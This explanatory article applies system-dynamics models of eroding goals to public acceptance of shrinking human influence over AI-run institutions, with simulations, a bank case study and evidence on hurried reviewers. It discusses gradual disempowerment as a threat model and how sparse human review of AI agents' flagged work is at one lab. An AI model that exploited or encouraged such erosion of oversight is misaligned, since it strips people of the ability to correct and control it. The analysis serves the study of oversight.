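# Eroding goals and shifting baselines in public acceptance of reduced human influence

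## What human influence means and how people judge whether they have enough of it

Eroding goals and shifting baselines both describe how a standard can fall without anyone deciding to lower it. System dynamics is the study of how feedback shapes the behaviour of firms, economies and other systems. Researchers in that field use "eroding goals", or "drift to low performance", for cases where poor results lower the goal and the lower goal then weakens the effort to improve. Ecologists use "shifting baseline syndrome" for cases where people think a depleted sea or forest is normal because they never knew, or no longer remember, a richer one.

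Both ideas are relevant to how the public responds to artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, governments and households are handing tasks and decisions to AI systems, and at each step people can ask whether humans still have enough influence. If they answer by comparing the present with their recent experience, each handover may lower the standard by which they judge the next one. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and studying it requires a few definitions.

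### Formal and effective influence

Human influence is the degree to which what people want changes what institutions, markets and machines do. People have influence over an outcome if it would have been different had they wanted something else. A tenant whose landlord happens to paint the hallway her favourite colour gets what she wants without having influenced the choice. People can likewise be content, and even rich, without having any influence over the world they live in.

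Formal influence is the right to decide or object, and effective influence is the difference that using that right makes. Suppose a housing office refuses a man a benefit and the law lets him appeal. An official gives him half an hour, reads his papers and confirms the refusal, as she has confirmed every refusal she has reviewed. The man has formal influence but, as far as anyone can tell, no effective influence.

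The hedge matters because an office that makes no mistakes would also have no successful appeals. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know what happens when an appeal has a good case, such as when the office has misread the man's income by a factor of ten. If the refusal still stands, the hearing changes nothing. A right of appeal can also do some good even if no appeal succeeds, if clerks take more care over their decisions because they know a colleague may check them. The statute book shows whether a right of appeal exists, but finding out what difference it makes requires case files and comparisons, and even those may not be enough.

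Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* People might delegate so much, and lose so many of the means of taking it back, that they keep formal authority but lose effective influence. Delegation itself does not count as a loss, because people can have what the paper calls meaningful agency without supervising every action. They need the practical ability to shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. A firm that hands its payroll to software, for example, keeps this agency if it can take the work back next month. Sienicki and Sienicki also put agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but warn that the scale is uncalibrated and does not specify how influence is spread among people. The second limitation is serious because a country in which ten executives steer every AI system and nobody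 else can steer any would still have human influence, though few of its citizens would accept that arrangement.

### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step, without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in work, government and culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen in each area. In the economy, AI takes over labour and then also decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, so workers decide much of what the economy produces through what they buy. If money stops flowing mainly to workers, they lose that influence along with their wages. In culture, AI systems produce more of the songs, stories and news, choose which of them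 people see, and act as companions, tutors and therapists. In the state, they take on administration, policing, defence, and the drafting and interpretation of law. All this can happen without any AI system scheming against people, because firms and states that hold back from adopting AI lose ground to rivals that adopt it.

People could lose influence as well as work when AI replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit levers, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit influence people have because institutions cannot run without them. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably willing to cooperate. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, and officials can bend a rule that would do harm. Once AI does the taxable work, the policing and the paperwork, governments no longer have that reason and people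 can no longer refuse or bend the rules in those roles. The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and so has less need to listen to its citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and expects the same of governments that come to depend on taxes on AI capital. Kulveit and colleagues write that democratic processes, such as elections, "might persist formally but become less meaningful", and that companies made rich by AI could use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of more AI. They think the loss of influence could become irreversible, but critics, including *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), question the mechanisms behind this conclusion.

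### Reference points and feedback loops

Nobody can measure human influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues concede that researchers lack external reference points for judging how well many of the systems in question serve people. The implicit influence people have because society needs their labour and thought is especially hard to notice, because no one has ever lived in a society that could do without them.

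People judge whether their present level of influence is acceptable by comparing it with another level, called a reference point. This may be what they had last year, what their neighbours have, what the law promises them, or what their parents say things used to be like. The choice of reference point can determine the judgment by itself. If an insurer closes its local offices and keeps a telephone line answered by a human, two customers can agree on every fact about the service and still judge it differently. One has been a customer for thirty years and remembers an agent who knew her and could settle a small claim on the spot, so she finds the telephone line a poor substitute. The other came from a rival that offered only a chatbot, and finds the telephone line generous.

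Whether a reference point stays fixed matters a good deal because of feedback loops. A feedback loop is a closed chain of causes in which the level of something affects a decision and the decision changes the level. Donella Meadows, in *Thinking in Systems*, an introduction to system dynamics, distinguishes two kinds. A balancing loop reduces the gap between the current level of something and a goal, which is the level somebody wants, and it pushes back against change in either direction. In a reinforcing loop, a change causes more change in the same direction, as when interest on savings earns more interest, and the result is exponential growth or a runaway collapse.

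A thermostat is the usual example of a balancing loop. Someone sets the dial to 20 °C, and when the room cools below that, the heater comes on and closes the gap. Now suppose the heater is slightly too weak for the winter. Its output rises with the gap, but when it is 0 °C outside, it can only hold the room at nine tenths of the dial setting. With the dial at 20 °C, the room settles at 18 °C, and the two-degree gap stays the same all winter.

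Now suppose the dial drifts toward the room's recent temperature. When the dial reaches 18, the heater eases off and the room settles at 16.2. The dial follows, and the room drops to about 14.6. By the tenth round the room is at 7 °C. The heater moves the room toward the dial and the drift moves the dial toward the room, so each alone is a balancing loop. Together they form a reinforcing loop, in which a colder room lowers the dial, which cools the room further. Meanwhile the gap between dial and room shrinks from 2 degrees to 1.8 and then to 1.6, so anyone who watches only the gap will report steady improvement.

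In the thermostat analogy, the room's temperature is the influence people actually have, and the dial setting is the influence they expect. The heater is whatever they do to close the gap, such as complaining, voting, suing, striking or taking their business elsewhere.

Two features of the thermostat also apply to human influence. First, the dial starts to slide down only when the heater falls short of the setting. If the heater could hold the room at 20 degrees, there would be no reason to lower the dial. Second, a lower setting makes the room colder only if the dial controls the heater. If the heater ran on a timer, turning the dial down to 5 would not change the temperature.

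### How much people delegate in late 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), a report on Anthropic's amended stock-market prospectus. Over the three months to the end of September, the average amount of code added per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

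Anthropic has tried to measure how much Claude decides what to build, as well as how much code it writes. In September it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) to let outsiders follow how far AI is building its own successors. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development and collaborates on more than 90% of it, but works with full autonomy on none. Leading, on a scale borrowed from the research group Epoch AI, means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while humans only supervise. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the February figure as under 1% and explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude investigated how each kind of task gets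 done, and a separate Claude model then assigned the level. An AI system thus graded the extent of its own involvement, which is a reason to treat 26% as an estimate, though self-grading doesn't easily explain a rise from under 1% in half a year.

The figures on supervision are better evidence of human influence than the figures on code. About 30,000 AI agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Reuters, and made more than a billion decisions that month. Software screens every action in advance, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags some 100,000 transcripts a week. 凤凰网 reports that about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer, though Anthropic's staff may be entitled to read any of them. Staff may still be in control, because they design the screening, set the research goals and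 can change both. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive models safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

Households have begun to delegate too. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. Personal accounts had previously needed a subscription starting at $100 a month to use them, Keverenge notes in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). A Dot keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026), gives the example of a Dot that detects a price cut on a television its user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz reports in *Dots opens up* (2026) that Dots can also sign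 in to websites with a password manager and, in the US, complete purchases through a feature called Wallet once the user approves them.

Those approvals are a clear example of formal influence. How much effective influence they give users depends on how often users say no, and on whether the agent passed over an offer they would have preferred to the one it showed them. Someone who reads each request and turns down the bad ones is using the agent as an assistant, while someone who taps "approve" forty times a week without reading is more like the official who confirms every refusal.

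Small delegations like these may also add up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's everyday use of AI, argues that workers will probably face competition from humans working with AI assistants before they face it from AI agents alone. If these teams outcompete others because they are more efficient, but their work reflects values that people working without AI would not have chosen, important work drifts away from what humans want even though a human took part in all of it.

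### Three claims

The hypothesis that people will come to accept less and less human influence, and lose more of it as a result, contains three separate claims:

1. Human influence is falling.
2. People's expectations of human influence follow it down.
3. Lower expectations speed the fall.

Each needs its own evidence, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. For example, the figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show that delegation is growing fast, which is compatible with a fall in influence but doesn't demonstrate one. Demonstrating a fall would require tracking effective influence over time, for instance by comparing how often an appeal, a veto or a vote changed the outcome this year with how often it did ten years ago. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some indicators, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount of money they spend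 unsupervised, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still affect results. Most of this measuring has yet to be done.

Evidence about expectations has to come from asking people how much human say they consider acceptable, repeatedly over the years or across age groups, and comparing their answers with what they have actually experienced. A survey in which most respondents say they are happy with automated decisions would not be enough. Some may have lowered their standard, which is what eroding goals means, but others could give the same answer without having done so. They may have kept their standard and found that the machine meets it, or found that the machine fails it and given up complaining.

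The claim that lower expectations speed the loss of influence, as well as result from it, is the hardest to establish. It requires evidence that people who expect less influence also do less to defend it, and that companies and governments automate further because of this. Competition might drive automation at the same pace whatever the public expects. Expectations would then still fall as influence fell, but raising them would not slow the loss.

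## How a goal tied to past performance falls: the floating-goal model

Meadows (1991) opened a newspaper column about falling standards by reporting that American authorities had closed ocean beaches or warned swimmers away from them at least 1,400 times the previous summer. California had 338 closings and Maryland had none, but Maryland's water may have been no cleaner, because the state did not close beaches. Meadows objected to a proposal for national rules on when to close a beach, because they would standardise the definition of pollution without removing any of it. People who would once have been outraged by any sewage on a beach were asking for a uniform warning about it.

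Meadows explained that the gap between what people want and what they have prompts them to make an effort, but the gap also shrinks if they come to want less. Then the effort stops, results get worse, and people get used to the worse results too. She saw this in her own running, where her target fell from six miles to four, then two, then none. She also saw it in the federal budget. A deficit of $100 billion would once have disgraced an administration, but by 1991 one of more than $300 billion was barely news.

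Some of her examples fit the explanation better than others. In one, a car repair shop with superb mechanics attracts more customers than it can serve. It raises its prices, hires in a hurry, and gets worse until the extra customers leave. Quality falls, but the owner may have kept her standard and been unable to train people fast enough to meet it. Wetlands are a better case, because the government had an explicit goal, "no net loss", and then decided that the country could lose a third of what remained. But the column offers no evidence that poor results led to the change, and pressure from developers could also explain it. The beach example could also support the opposite conclusion. Without a common definition of a polluted beach, nobody can compare Maryland with New York or tell whether either is getting worse, so uniform rules might help the people who want the sewage gone.

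Meadows proposed two remedies: hold goals absolute, whatever the current results, or set them by the best past performance instead of the worst. She thought the second might have had her running marathons. In *Thinking in Systems* she explains why people tend to set goals by their worst performance. They dismiss their best results as flukes and remember the bad ones, so they think they are doing worse than they are and set their goals accordingly. A runner whose daily distance varies between three and five miles will aim for three if she goes by her bad days, even though she has not slowed down. If she goes by her good days, the same loop can improve her running, because each better run raises the target for the next.

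### From Forrester to Senge

Jay Forrester, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor who founded system dynamics, had been writing about this idea since the 1960s, before the column appeared. Forrester (1972) explained it to American church officials in *Churches at the Transition Between Growth and World Equilibrium*. He told them that the goal a society actually works towards depends on a long-term value, on "traditional past accomplishment", and on how much weight each gets. If past accomplishment gets all the weight, people are only trying to do as well as they did before. Adversity will usually leave them a little short, and that lower performance becomes the tradition they try to match next time.

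Forrester's example was a young company whose founders care about quality. Under pressure, quality slips. If the founders get used to this, they have to cut their prices, and the lower revenue can't pay for even the reduced quality. A strong founder can prevent the slide by insisting on the original standard. Forrester thought constitutions and laws, backed by religion, do the same for a country.

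He still thought standards should sometimes change. In much of the paper he complains that Christian values, which had suited an expanding society, were out of date on a crowded planet. He admired the US Constitution because it is hard enough to amend that a passing mood cannot change it, but easy enough that people do not give up on it altogether.

The idea reached managers through Peter Senge's *The Fifth Discipline* (1990). According to the simulation software company isee systems, an appendix to that book gave the first formal description of the pattern as a "system archetype", a feedback structure common to many settings. Managers know it as "drifting goals". Senge also wrote about "creative tension", the pull between a vision and present reality, which people can relieve by improving reality or by scaling back the vision. He credits the term to the writer Robert Fritz in the notes to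 MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Leader’s New Work*.

The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes* gives several reasons why people lower a goal instead of improving performance. Corrective action takes money and attention, is slow to work, and may fail. It also means admitting that something is wrong, after which people start looking for someone to blame. Lowering the goal closes the gap immediately and requires neither money nor attention. In the article's invented example, a company speeds up its production lines to save money, and its potato snacks slowly get worse. When managers finally ask customers why sales are falling, they discover that quality first dropped below the standard more than ten years earlier. Kim, in *System Archetypes at a Glance*, advises managers who want to avoid this to find out what drives how their goals are set.

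### A fixed goal, a floating goal and a mixture

Forrester's description is easy to write as equations. Barlas and Yasarcan (2007), in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, simulate an organisation that has just started an improvement programme, such as a training course meant to raise customer satisfaction. Performance starts at 100 and can reach at most 1,000. It falls by up to 10 points a day when nobody works on it, and staff can add at most 15 points a day.

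With a fixed goal, the basic rule is:

improvement per day = (goal − performance) / adjustment time

If the gap is 100 points and the adjustment time is 10 days, staff aim to gain 10 points today. Tomorrow the gap is 90 and they aim for 9, so performance rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In Barlas and Yasarcan's version, staff also estimate how much performance decays each day and make up for that loss in addition to closing the gap. With a goal of 750, performance climbs to 750 and stays there.

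In the floating-goal model, management still announces a stated goal, but staff work towards an implicit goal of their own. The implicit goal starts at the stated goal and then drifts, after a delay, towards their traditional performance, a moving average of past results. This time the programme fails because staff have been performing far below the stated goal, come to see that level as normal, and stop trying to get much beyond it. Because the average still includes the poor early weeks, the implicit goal can fall below what staff are already achieving.

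The last version mixes the two:

implicit goal = w × stated goal + (1 − w) × traditional performance

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far staff believe in the stated goal. In the run with w = 0.5 and a stated goal of 1,000, the implicit goal drops sharply and then recovers, and performance follows it up towards 1,000. At this weight, the implicit goal is halfway between traditional performance and the stated goal, so traditional performance of 200 gives an implicit goal of 600, 600 gives 800, and 900 gives 950. As long as performance is below the stated goal, the implicit goal is above performance, so staff always have a reason to improve.

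Barlas and Yasarcan consider this too optimistic because it implies that any organisation with some belief in its stated goal will eventually reach it, however badly things go at first. In practice, people have deadlines and can become discouraged.

### Giving up, and lowering the goal on purpose

To represent this, they give the programme 200 days and make motivation depend on whether the goal still looks feasible. Staff compare the time they would need at top speed with the time left. Motivation is full while the ratio of time needed to time left is below 0.7, and disappears when the ratio reaches about 2. Lower motivation reduces both the effort staff can make and the weight w they give to the stated goal.

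The result now depends on how ambitious the stated goal is. To reach a goal of 1,000, staff would need at least 180 of the 200 days. The implicit goal falls and then recovers, which raises performance. But as the deadline approaches, staff see that they won't make it, and both decline again until the end of the run. To reach a goal of 750, staff would need at least 130 days. The implicit goal again falls and recovers, but the recovery lasts and performance reaches 750.

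A further version of the model adds impatience, which makes things worse. Staff also estimate how much they could achieve in the next 12 days, and lose faith in the stated goal if the estimate is discouraging. With a goal of 600, they now stagnate for a long time and then give up. With a goal of 450, they recover for about four months before giving up, and they succeed only when the goal is lowered to 400.

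Some evidence suggests that people behave like this. In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (2017), Gary, Yang and colleagues had managers, and later students, run a simulated airline. Some had a moderate profit target, equal to the median result in pilot tests, and others had a "stretch" target at the 90th percentile. Only 19% of the management teams and 13% of the students with a stretch target met it or came close, and stretch targets did not significantly raise average profits. Students in the two groups were about equally committed to their targets before the first of three rounds, but before the last round, commitment averaged 4.0 out of 10 in the stretch group and 6.1 in the moderate group.

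Gary and colleagues also calculate that by then the stretch group was aiming 47% below its target, compared with 18% below in the moderate group. They did not ask the students what profit they were aiming for, but inferred each student's goal from Forrester's formula, using the student's commitment as the weight w. The percentages therefore do not test the formula. The direct evidence is the fall in commitment, which was larger among students who had missed their target by more.

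Barlas and Yasarcan's solution is to let managers lower the stated goal at first and raise it later. Their simulated manager can see only results, not motivation or implicit goals. The manager projects the recent trend up to 90 days ahead and sets the stated goal at the projected level. The goal can never exceed 1,000, and it must always be above current performance by a minimum amount, which is 45 points when the manager looks 90 days ahead. Starting from a stated goal of 900, the manager cuts it heavily, staff regain their motivation, and the goal then rises with their results. In 200 days performance reaches about 500, compared with 400 for the same impatient staff under a fixed goal. With 350 days it reaches 750, and with 500 days the full 1,000.

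This seems to contradict Meadows, since the manager reacts to bad results by lowering the goal, but the manager keeps the ideal of 1,000 in view and the lowered goal is always higher than what staff are currently achieving. Meadows's runner lost sight of her ideal and cut her goal from six miles to four because four was what she had been running. A manager who forgot the ideal would be in a weaker position, because the minimum is tied to current performance and would fall if performance fell for some outside reason. Barlas and Yasarcan chose most of their constants for convenience, so the simulations show what could happen in an organisation of this kind but not how often it does.

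### An illustration with human influence

The same structure can describe human influence. The following example is illustrative, and none of its numbers come from measurements. Let H be the influence people actually have and G the level they expect. S is a fixed standard, such as the level that a constitution promises, and d is the amount of influence that people lose to automation each year. Then:

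dH/dt = (G − H)/τ − d

dG/dt = (wS + (1 − w)H − G)/θ

The left-hand sides are the yearly changes in H and G. In the first equation, people who have less influence than they expect act and win some back, while automation takes away d points each year. The time τ (tau) measures how slowly their efforts work. If τ is 5 years and the gap is 10 points, people win back influence at a rate of 2 points a year. In the second equation, the expected level moves towards a mixture of the fixed standard and present influence, and θ (theta) measures how slowly it moves. The weight w is the same as before.

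To find where influence comes to rest, set both changes to zero. The first equation gives G − H = dτ, so the gap must be just large enough for people to win back each year what automation takes. The second gives G = wS + (1 − w)H, and subtracting H from both sides gives G − H = w(S − H). Both expressions describe the same gap, so w(S − H) = dτ, and therefore:

H = S − dτ/w

Suppose S is 100, d is 2 points a year and τ is 5 years, so that dτ is 10. If people judge only by the fixed standard (w = 1), influence settles at 90. It settles at 80 if they give the standard half the weight, and at 60 if they give it a quarter. In all three cases, people have 10 points less influence than they expect. People who have lost 40 points are as discontented as people who have lost 10, because they now expect 70 rather than 100.

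If they give the standard no weight, influence has no resting level. With θ also at 5 years, the gap settles at 5 points, which is enough to recover only 1 of the 2 points lost to automation each year. Influence and expectations therefore both keep falling by one point a year. This resembles the thermostat whose dial follows the room, except that the room lost heat more slowly as it cooled, while automation removes the same amount of influence every year.

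The table shows how the four cases develop if influence and expectations both start at 100 and θ is 5 years throughout.

| Weight on the fixed standard (w) | H after 10 years | H after 20 years | H after 50 years | Resting level of H | Gap after 10 years | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 90 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 89.6 | 85.3 | 80.9 | 80 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 69.8 | 60 | 6.1 | 10 |
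| 0 | 87.5 | 77.5 | 47.5 | none | 4.9 | 5 |

After ten years, the four populations' levels of influence are within four points of each other, although one population has almost stopped losing influence and another will never stop. Anyone measuring influence with an error of a few points could not tell them apart. Discontent would be a misleading guide at this stage, because the people who have lost the most influence are the least dissatisfied.

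Whenever w is above zero, the gap settles at dτ, so steady discontent reflects how strong the pressure from automation is and how slowly people's efforts work. It doesn't measure how much influence people have already lost. A yearly poll asking whether people have as much say as they should could return the same answer for decades while both their say and their idea of how much they should have kept shrinking.

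Both of Meadows's remedies would help in this example, but influence would still settle at 90 rather than 100, because people act only when there is a gap between influence and the goal. The first remedy, holding the goal absolute, means w = 1. The second, setting the goal by the best past performance, gives the same result because the best past level was also 100. A third option, similar to the minimum in Barlas and Yasarcan's adaptive policy, is for people always to demand a fixed amount more influence than they have. Demanding 10 points more would stop the fall at whatever level influence had reached, and demanding 15 more would raise influence by a point a year.

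The staff in Barlas and Yasarcan's model recover completely with w = 0.5, while influence in this example gets stuck at 80, because the staff make up for the daily decay separately, before they deal with the gap. Citizens could try the same. Each time an office automated a decision, for instance, they could insist on a new right of appeal that restored as much influence as the change removed. If they always got the amount right, influence would return to 100 for any w above zero, though with w at zero it would only stop falling. Habituation does much less damage when people replace losses as they occur than when they wait until they feel dissatisfied.

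### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that discontent leads to effective action. If complaints, votes and strikes were half as effective, τ would be 10 years and the three resting levels would be 80, 60 and 20. If they had no effect, influence would fall by 2 points a year whatever people expected. The claim that lower expectations speed the loss of influence is therefore built into the equations, so they cannot be evidence for it.

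The equations also make effort proportional to the gap, so doubling the discontent doubles the resistance. Barlas and Yasarcan's simulations suggest this could fail when the gap is very large, because people may give up. It could also fail if, as Meadows argues in *Thinking in Systems*, people would react strongly to a sudden plunge but be lulled by a slow decline. The equations do not reproduce that difference. With w at zero and both time constants at 5 years, people eventually win back half of what they lose, whether they lose 20 points overnight or 2 points a year for ten years. Gradual loss is more dangerous than sudden loss only if the equations leave something out, such as people failing to notice small changes or a shock bringing them together to protest.

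A constant d is also a simplification. Automation might take less each year as people have less influence left to lose. If it took 2% of the remaining influence each year instead of 2 points, the resting levels would be about 91, 83 and 71, and the gaps about 9, 8 and 7. Discontent would then be lowest where people had lost most. But companies and governments might automate faster once they saw that people expected less, which would make the decline steeper than the table shows.

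H also puts influence over a payroll system, a criminal court and a newspaper on a single scale, as if the amounts could be added up. If a country's patients gained more say over their treatment while its defendants lost the chance of a human judge, H might not change, even though the defendants would be right to object. Like Sienicki and Sienicki's scale, H doesn't show how influence is spread across people, and G doesn't show how expectations are spread. An average gap of 10 points could mean that everyone is mildly irritated, or that a minority is furious and the rest have stopped caring, and the two would probably lead to different politics.

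The outcome depends on w. In theory, any value above zero gives a resting level, but in the example a w of 0.1 puts that level at zero, and with anything lower people run out of influence before they reach it. Simulation cannot supply the true value, which has to be estimated from an organisation that recorded both its standards and its results for long enough to show one following the other. One example is the bank for which Oliva and Sterman estimated how quickly a service standard eroded.

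## A bank's service standard: erosion measured, remedies simulated

In 1990 NatWest, a large British bank, began moving back-office work from its branches to processing centres in cheaper locations. One of these, a lending centre, handled personal loans, credit cards and small-business accounts for 20 branches in London's West End. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, used the centre's weekly records from June 1994 to May 1995, along with interviews and observation, to estimate how the staff's idea of a properly handled order changed.

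Orders arrived by telephone, by post and on computer-generated lists of overdrafts and missed payments, and managers expected staff to deal with every one within 24 hours. Staff could not let the queue grow in a busy week, and hiring took months, so they had to work more or spend less time on each order. Oliva (2001), in *Tradeoffs in Responses to Work Pressure in the Service Industry*, defines work pressure as the gap between the capacity the work requires and the capacity available. When work pressure rose by 5%, staff worked 1.8% harder, through shorter breaks and overtime, and cut the time per order by 3.2%. All but one of the 15 loan officers he interviewed admitted that when they were busy they put less effort into documenting transactions and selling other products, though staff also claimed to care deeply about customer service.

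### A standard that moved only downward

The standard in this study is the time that staff think each order deserves. The bank had no record of it, so Oliva and Sterman had to infer it from how long orders actually took. They fitted a floating goal with two speeds:

weekly change in standard = (actual time per order − standard) / adjustment time

The adjustment time can differ depending on whether staff are spending less or more time than the standard. The estimate was about 19 weeks for downward adjustments, and there was no sign that staff revised the standard upward.

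Suppose staff think an order should take 60 minutes, but the centre is short of people and they spend only 57. After 19 weeks their standard has fallen 63% of the way to 57, to about 58.1 minutes. If business then slackens and they spend 63 minutes on each order, the standard stays at 58.1.

The estimated standard fell by 4% during the year of data. It still fell when Oliva started the model in balance, so the fall was not an after-effect of the centre's opening. His regressions associate this fall with a 50% drop in expected sales. That is a large drop for 4% less time, although selling was one of the first things staff gave up under pressure. The figure comes from one year at one office, so it is rough at best.

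If standards only move down, they will erode even in an office with enough staff on average, because busy spells lower them and quiet spells don't raise them again. Oliva and Sterman ran 500 simulations with steady demand, and the standard fell by an average of 3.1% a year. By the estimates above, weekly work pressure that varies around zero with a standard deviation of only 4.4% would be enough to produce that rate.

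One year of data is weak evidence that people never raise their standards, especially if it contained few long quiet spells. Oliva and Sterman also tested the model with symmetric adjustment and with growing demand, and the equation shows why both tests matter. If the standard rises as easily as it falls, busy and quiet weeks roughly cancel out under steady demand, and nothing drives a lasting decline. Under growing demand, hiring lags behind orders, so busy weeks outnumber quiet ones. While work pressure stays at 5%, actual time stays 3.2% below the standard, and the standard falls at about 8% a year whether or not it could have risen in a quiet week. The asymmetry is therefore needed to explain a lasting decline in an office with stable demand, but the standard would fall without it in an office that is always short of staff.

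### How less care came to look like higher productivity

The most instructive simulation starts with a balanced centre and permanently raises orders by 10%. Five weeks later, the centre has no extra capacity and the standard is 2% lower. Staff cover the rest of the increase by working 3% more overtime and spending 5% less time on each order than the lowered standard requires.

Managers take about four months to adjust their estimate of how many people they need, and hiring takes another seven. Recruits are 35% as productive as experienced staff when they arrive and need about a year to catch up. By then the centre seems to need fewer of them, because everyone has got used to spending less time on each order. When the simulation settles, the standard is permanently 5.4% lower. With 10% more orders and 5.4% less time on each, total work has risen by only 4%.

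The managers unintentionally made this worse. They had no trusted measure of customer satisfaction, but they could count orders and hours. If staff who used to need 1,000 hours for a week's orders now need 950, the figures look the same whether they have found a better method or stopped documenting things properly. Managers took the change for a productivity gain and lowered their estimate of the staff required. Oliva calls this "false learning". It closes the gap between required and available capacity on paper, so the pressure seems to be over. But the centre then employs fewer people, who come under more pressure in the next busy period and cut the time per order again. In his simulations, the standard kept falling well after capacity and demand had come into balance.

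The equations for human influence assumed that lower expectations lead to a worse outcome, whereas at the bank a staffing calculation produced that effect. This could happen without anyone deciding that customers deserved less, or even noticing that they were getting less.

### The simulated remedies

Oliva and Sterman then used the model to look for policies that would protect the standard. In the base case for these tests, the standard declines by 1.28% a year, more slowly than in the 500 runs, so 1.28% is the right baseline for the other results. The last column of the table extends each rate over ten years.

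| Policy | Yearly change in the standard | A 60-minute standard after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | −1.28% | 52.7 minutes |
| External norm with half the weight | −0.77% | 55.5 minutes |
| Goal set 5% above full customer satisfaction | +0.86% | 65.4 minutes |
| Combined policy | +1.39% | 68.9 minutes |

An external norm, meaning a standard from outside the office such as a professional rule about how much care an order deserves, removed only 40% of the erosion. To see why, suppose the norm and the staff's own standard are both 60 minutes, and in a busy month staff take 57. With half the weight on the norm, the standard moves towards 58.5 instead of 57. It still falls because the norm doesn't relieve the staff shortage that made people hurry. The norm should slow the decline more as the standard falls further below it, so the decline may eventually level off, which an average yearly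 rate would not show. But if staff don't raise their standard, the norm cannot reverse the erosion that has already happened.

To raise the standard, managers had to push staff to deliver more than staff currently thought an order deserved. The goal of 5% above full satisfaction does this, but it has a weakness that the simulated gain of 0.86% a year may hide. What satisfies customers depends on what they expect, and Oliva writes that customers, like staff and managers, adjust their expectations to past performance. If customers come to expect less, staff need less time to satisfy them fully, and a goal set 5% above full satisfaction falls too. A goal set in minutes, or in errors per hundred orders, would not fall with customers' expectations.

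The other measures, faster hiring and more reliance on overtime, did not stop the erosion on their own, and neither did the norm. Training recruits faster achieved little because only 6% of the staff were inexperienced at any time. Oliva thought the 11 months of authorisation and hiring delays could realistically be halved at most. The combined policy did best, but it moved much of the strain from customers to staff. He warns elsewhere in the article that long periods of overtime tire people and make them less productive, which creates more overtime.

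All of this is model output, including a chart in the article that shows the centre's response "after implementation" of the recommendations.

### People who review automated decisions

An office where staff check an algorithm's refusals is much like the lending centre, because the quality of a check is hard to see, the number of checks is easy to count, and new reviewers take time to train. Oliva sorted services by how he expected them to respond to pressure. Fast-food workers follow a standard process, so they mainly work harder. Airline pilots have regulated hours and fixed procedures, so the airline has to add capacity. Claims adjusters handle varied cases in limited hours after long training, so he expected them to cut the time per case first. Human review of automated decisions looks most like claims adjusting, though Oliva predicted these responses from the model and did not measure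 them in these industries.

There is good evidence that reviewers with less time do less. In the US patent office, each promotion reduces an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10 to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. Courts' responses vary more. According to *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure*, when caseloads rose in two US federal appeals courts, Ninth Circuit judges wrote fewer dissents, while the Second Circuit took longer and reversed fewer decisions. The Second Circuit's response is more worrying for anyone relying on an appeal.

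Algorithms give busy reviewers an easy way to save time. In a laboratory experiment, people advising simulated customers were more willing to take an algorithm's advice when customers arrived quickly (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, *Algorithm Reliance*, 2026). Those with a heavy load and a good algorithm increasingly defaulted to it in later rounds. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that time pressure appeared to worsen the harm from wrong AI advice among pathologists, although they were generally more inclined to keep their own first assessment than to defer to the AI.

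None of this shows a standard eroding, because reviewers may hurry in a busy week and return to their usual checking afterwards. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models this behaviour in a theoretical queue, where a reviewer with a backlog rationally checks only the riskier AI outputs and spends less time on those, because every minute of checking delays other work. Missed errors come back as extra work and lengthen the queue. The reviewer's standard never changes, so full checking would return if the backlog cleared.

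*What's in a Queue* (Kagan, 2026) found a temporary effect of this kind in experiments with online workers who filled grocery orders. They worked about 20% faster after seeing a new order arrive. Another group, which couldn't see the queue, had about the same overall speed and error rate, which suggests that the first group offset its bursts by slowing down in quiet periods. But these sessions took about half an hour and nobody cut the staff afterwards, whereas the damage at the bank built up over months, partly through staffing.

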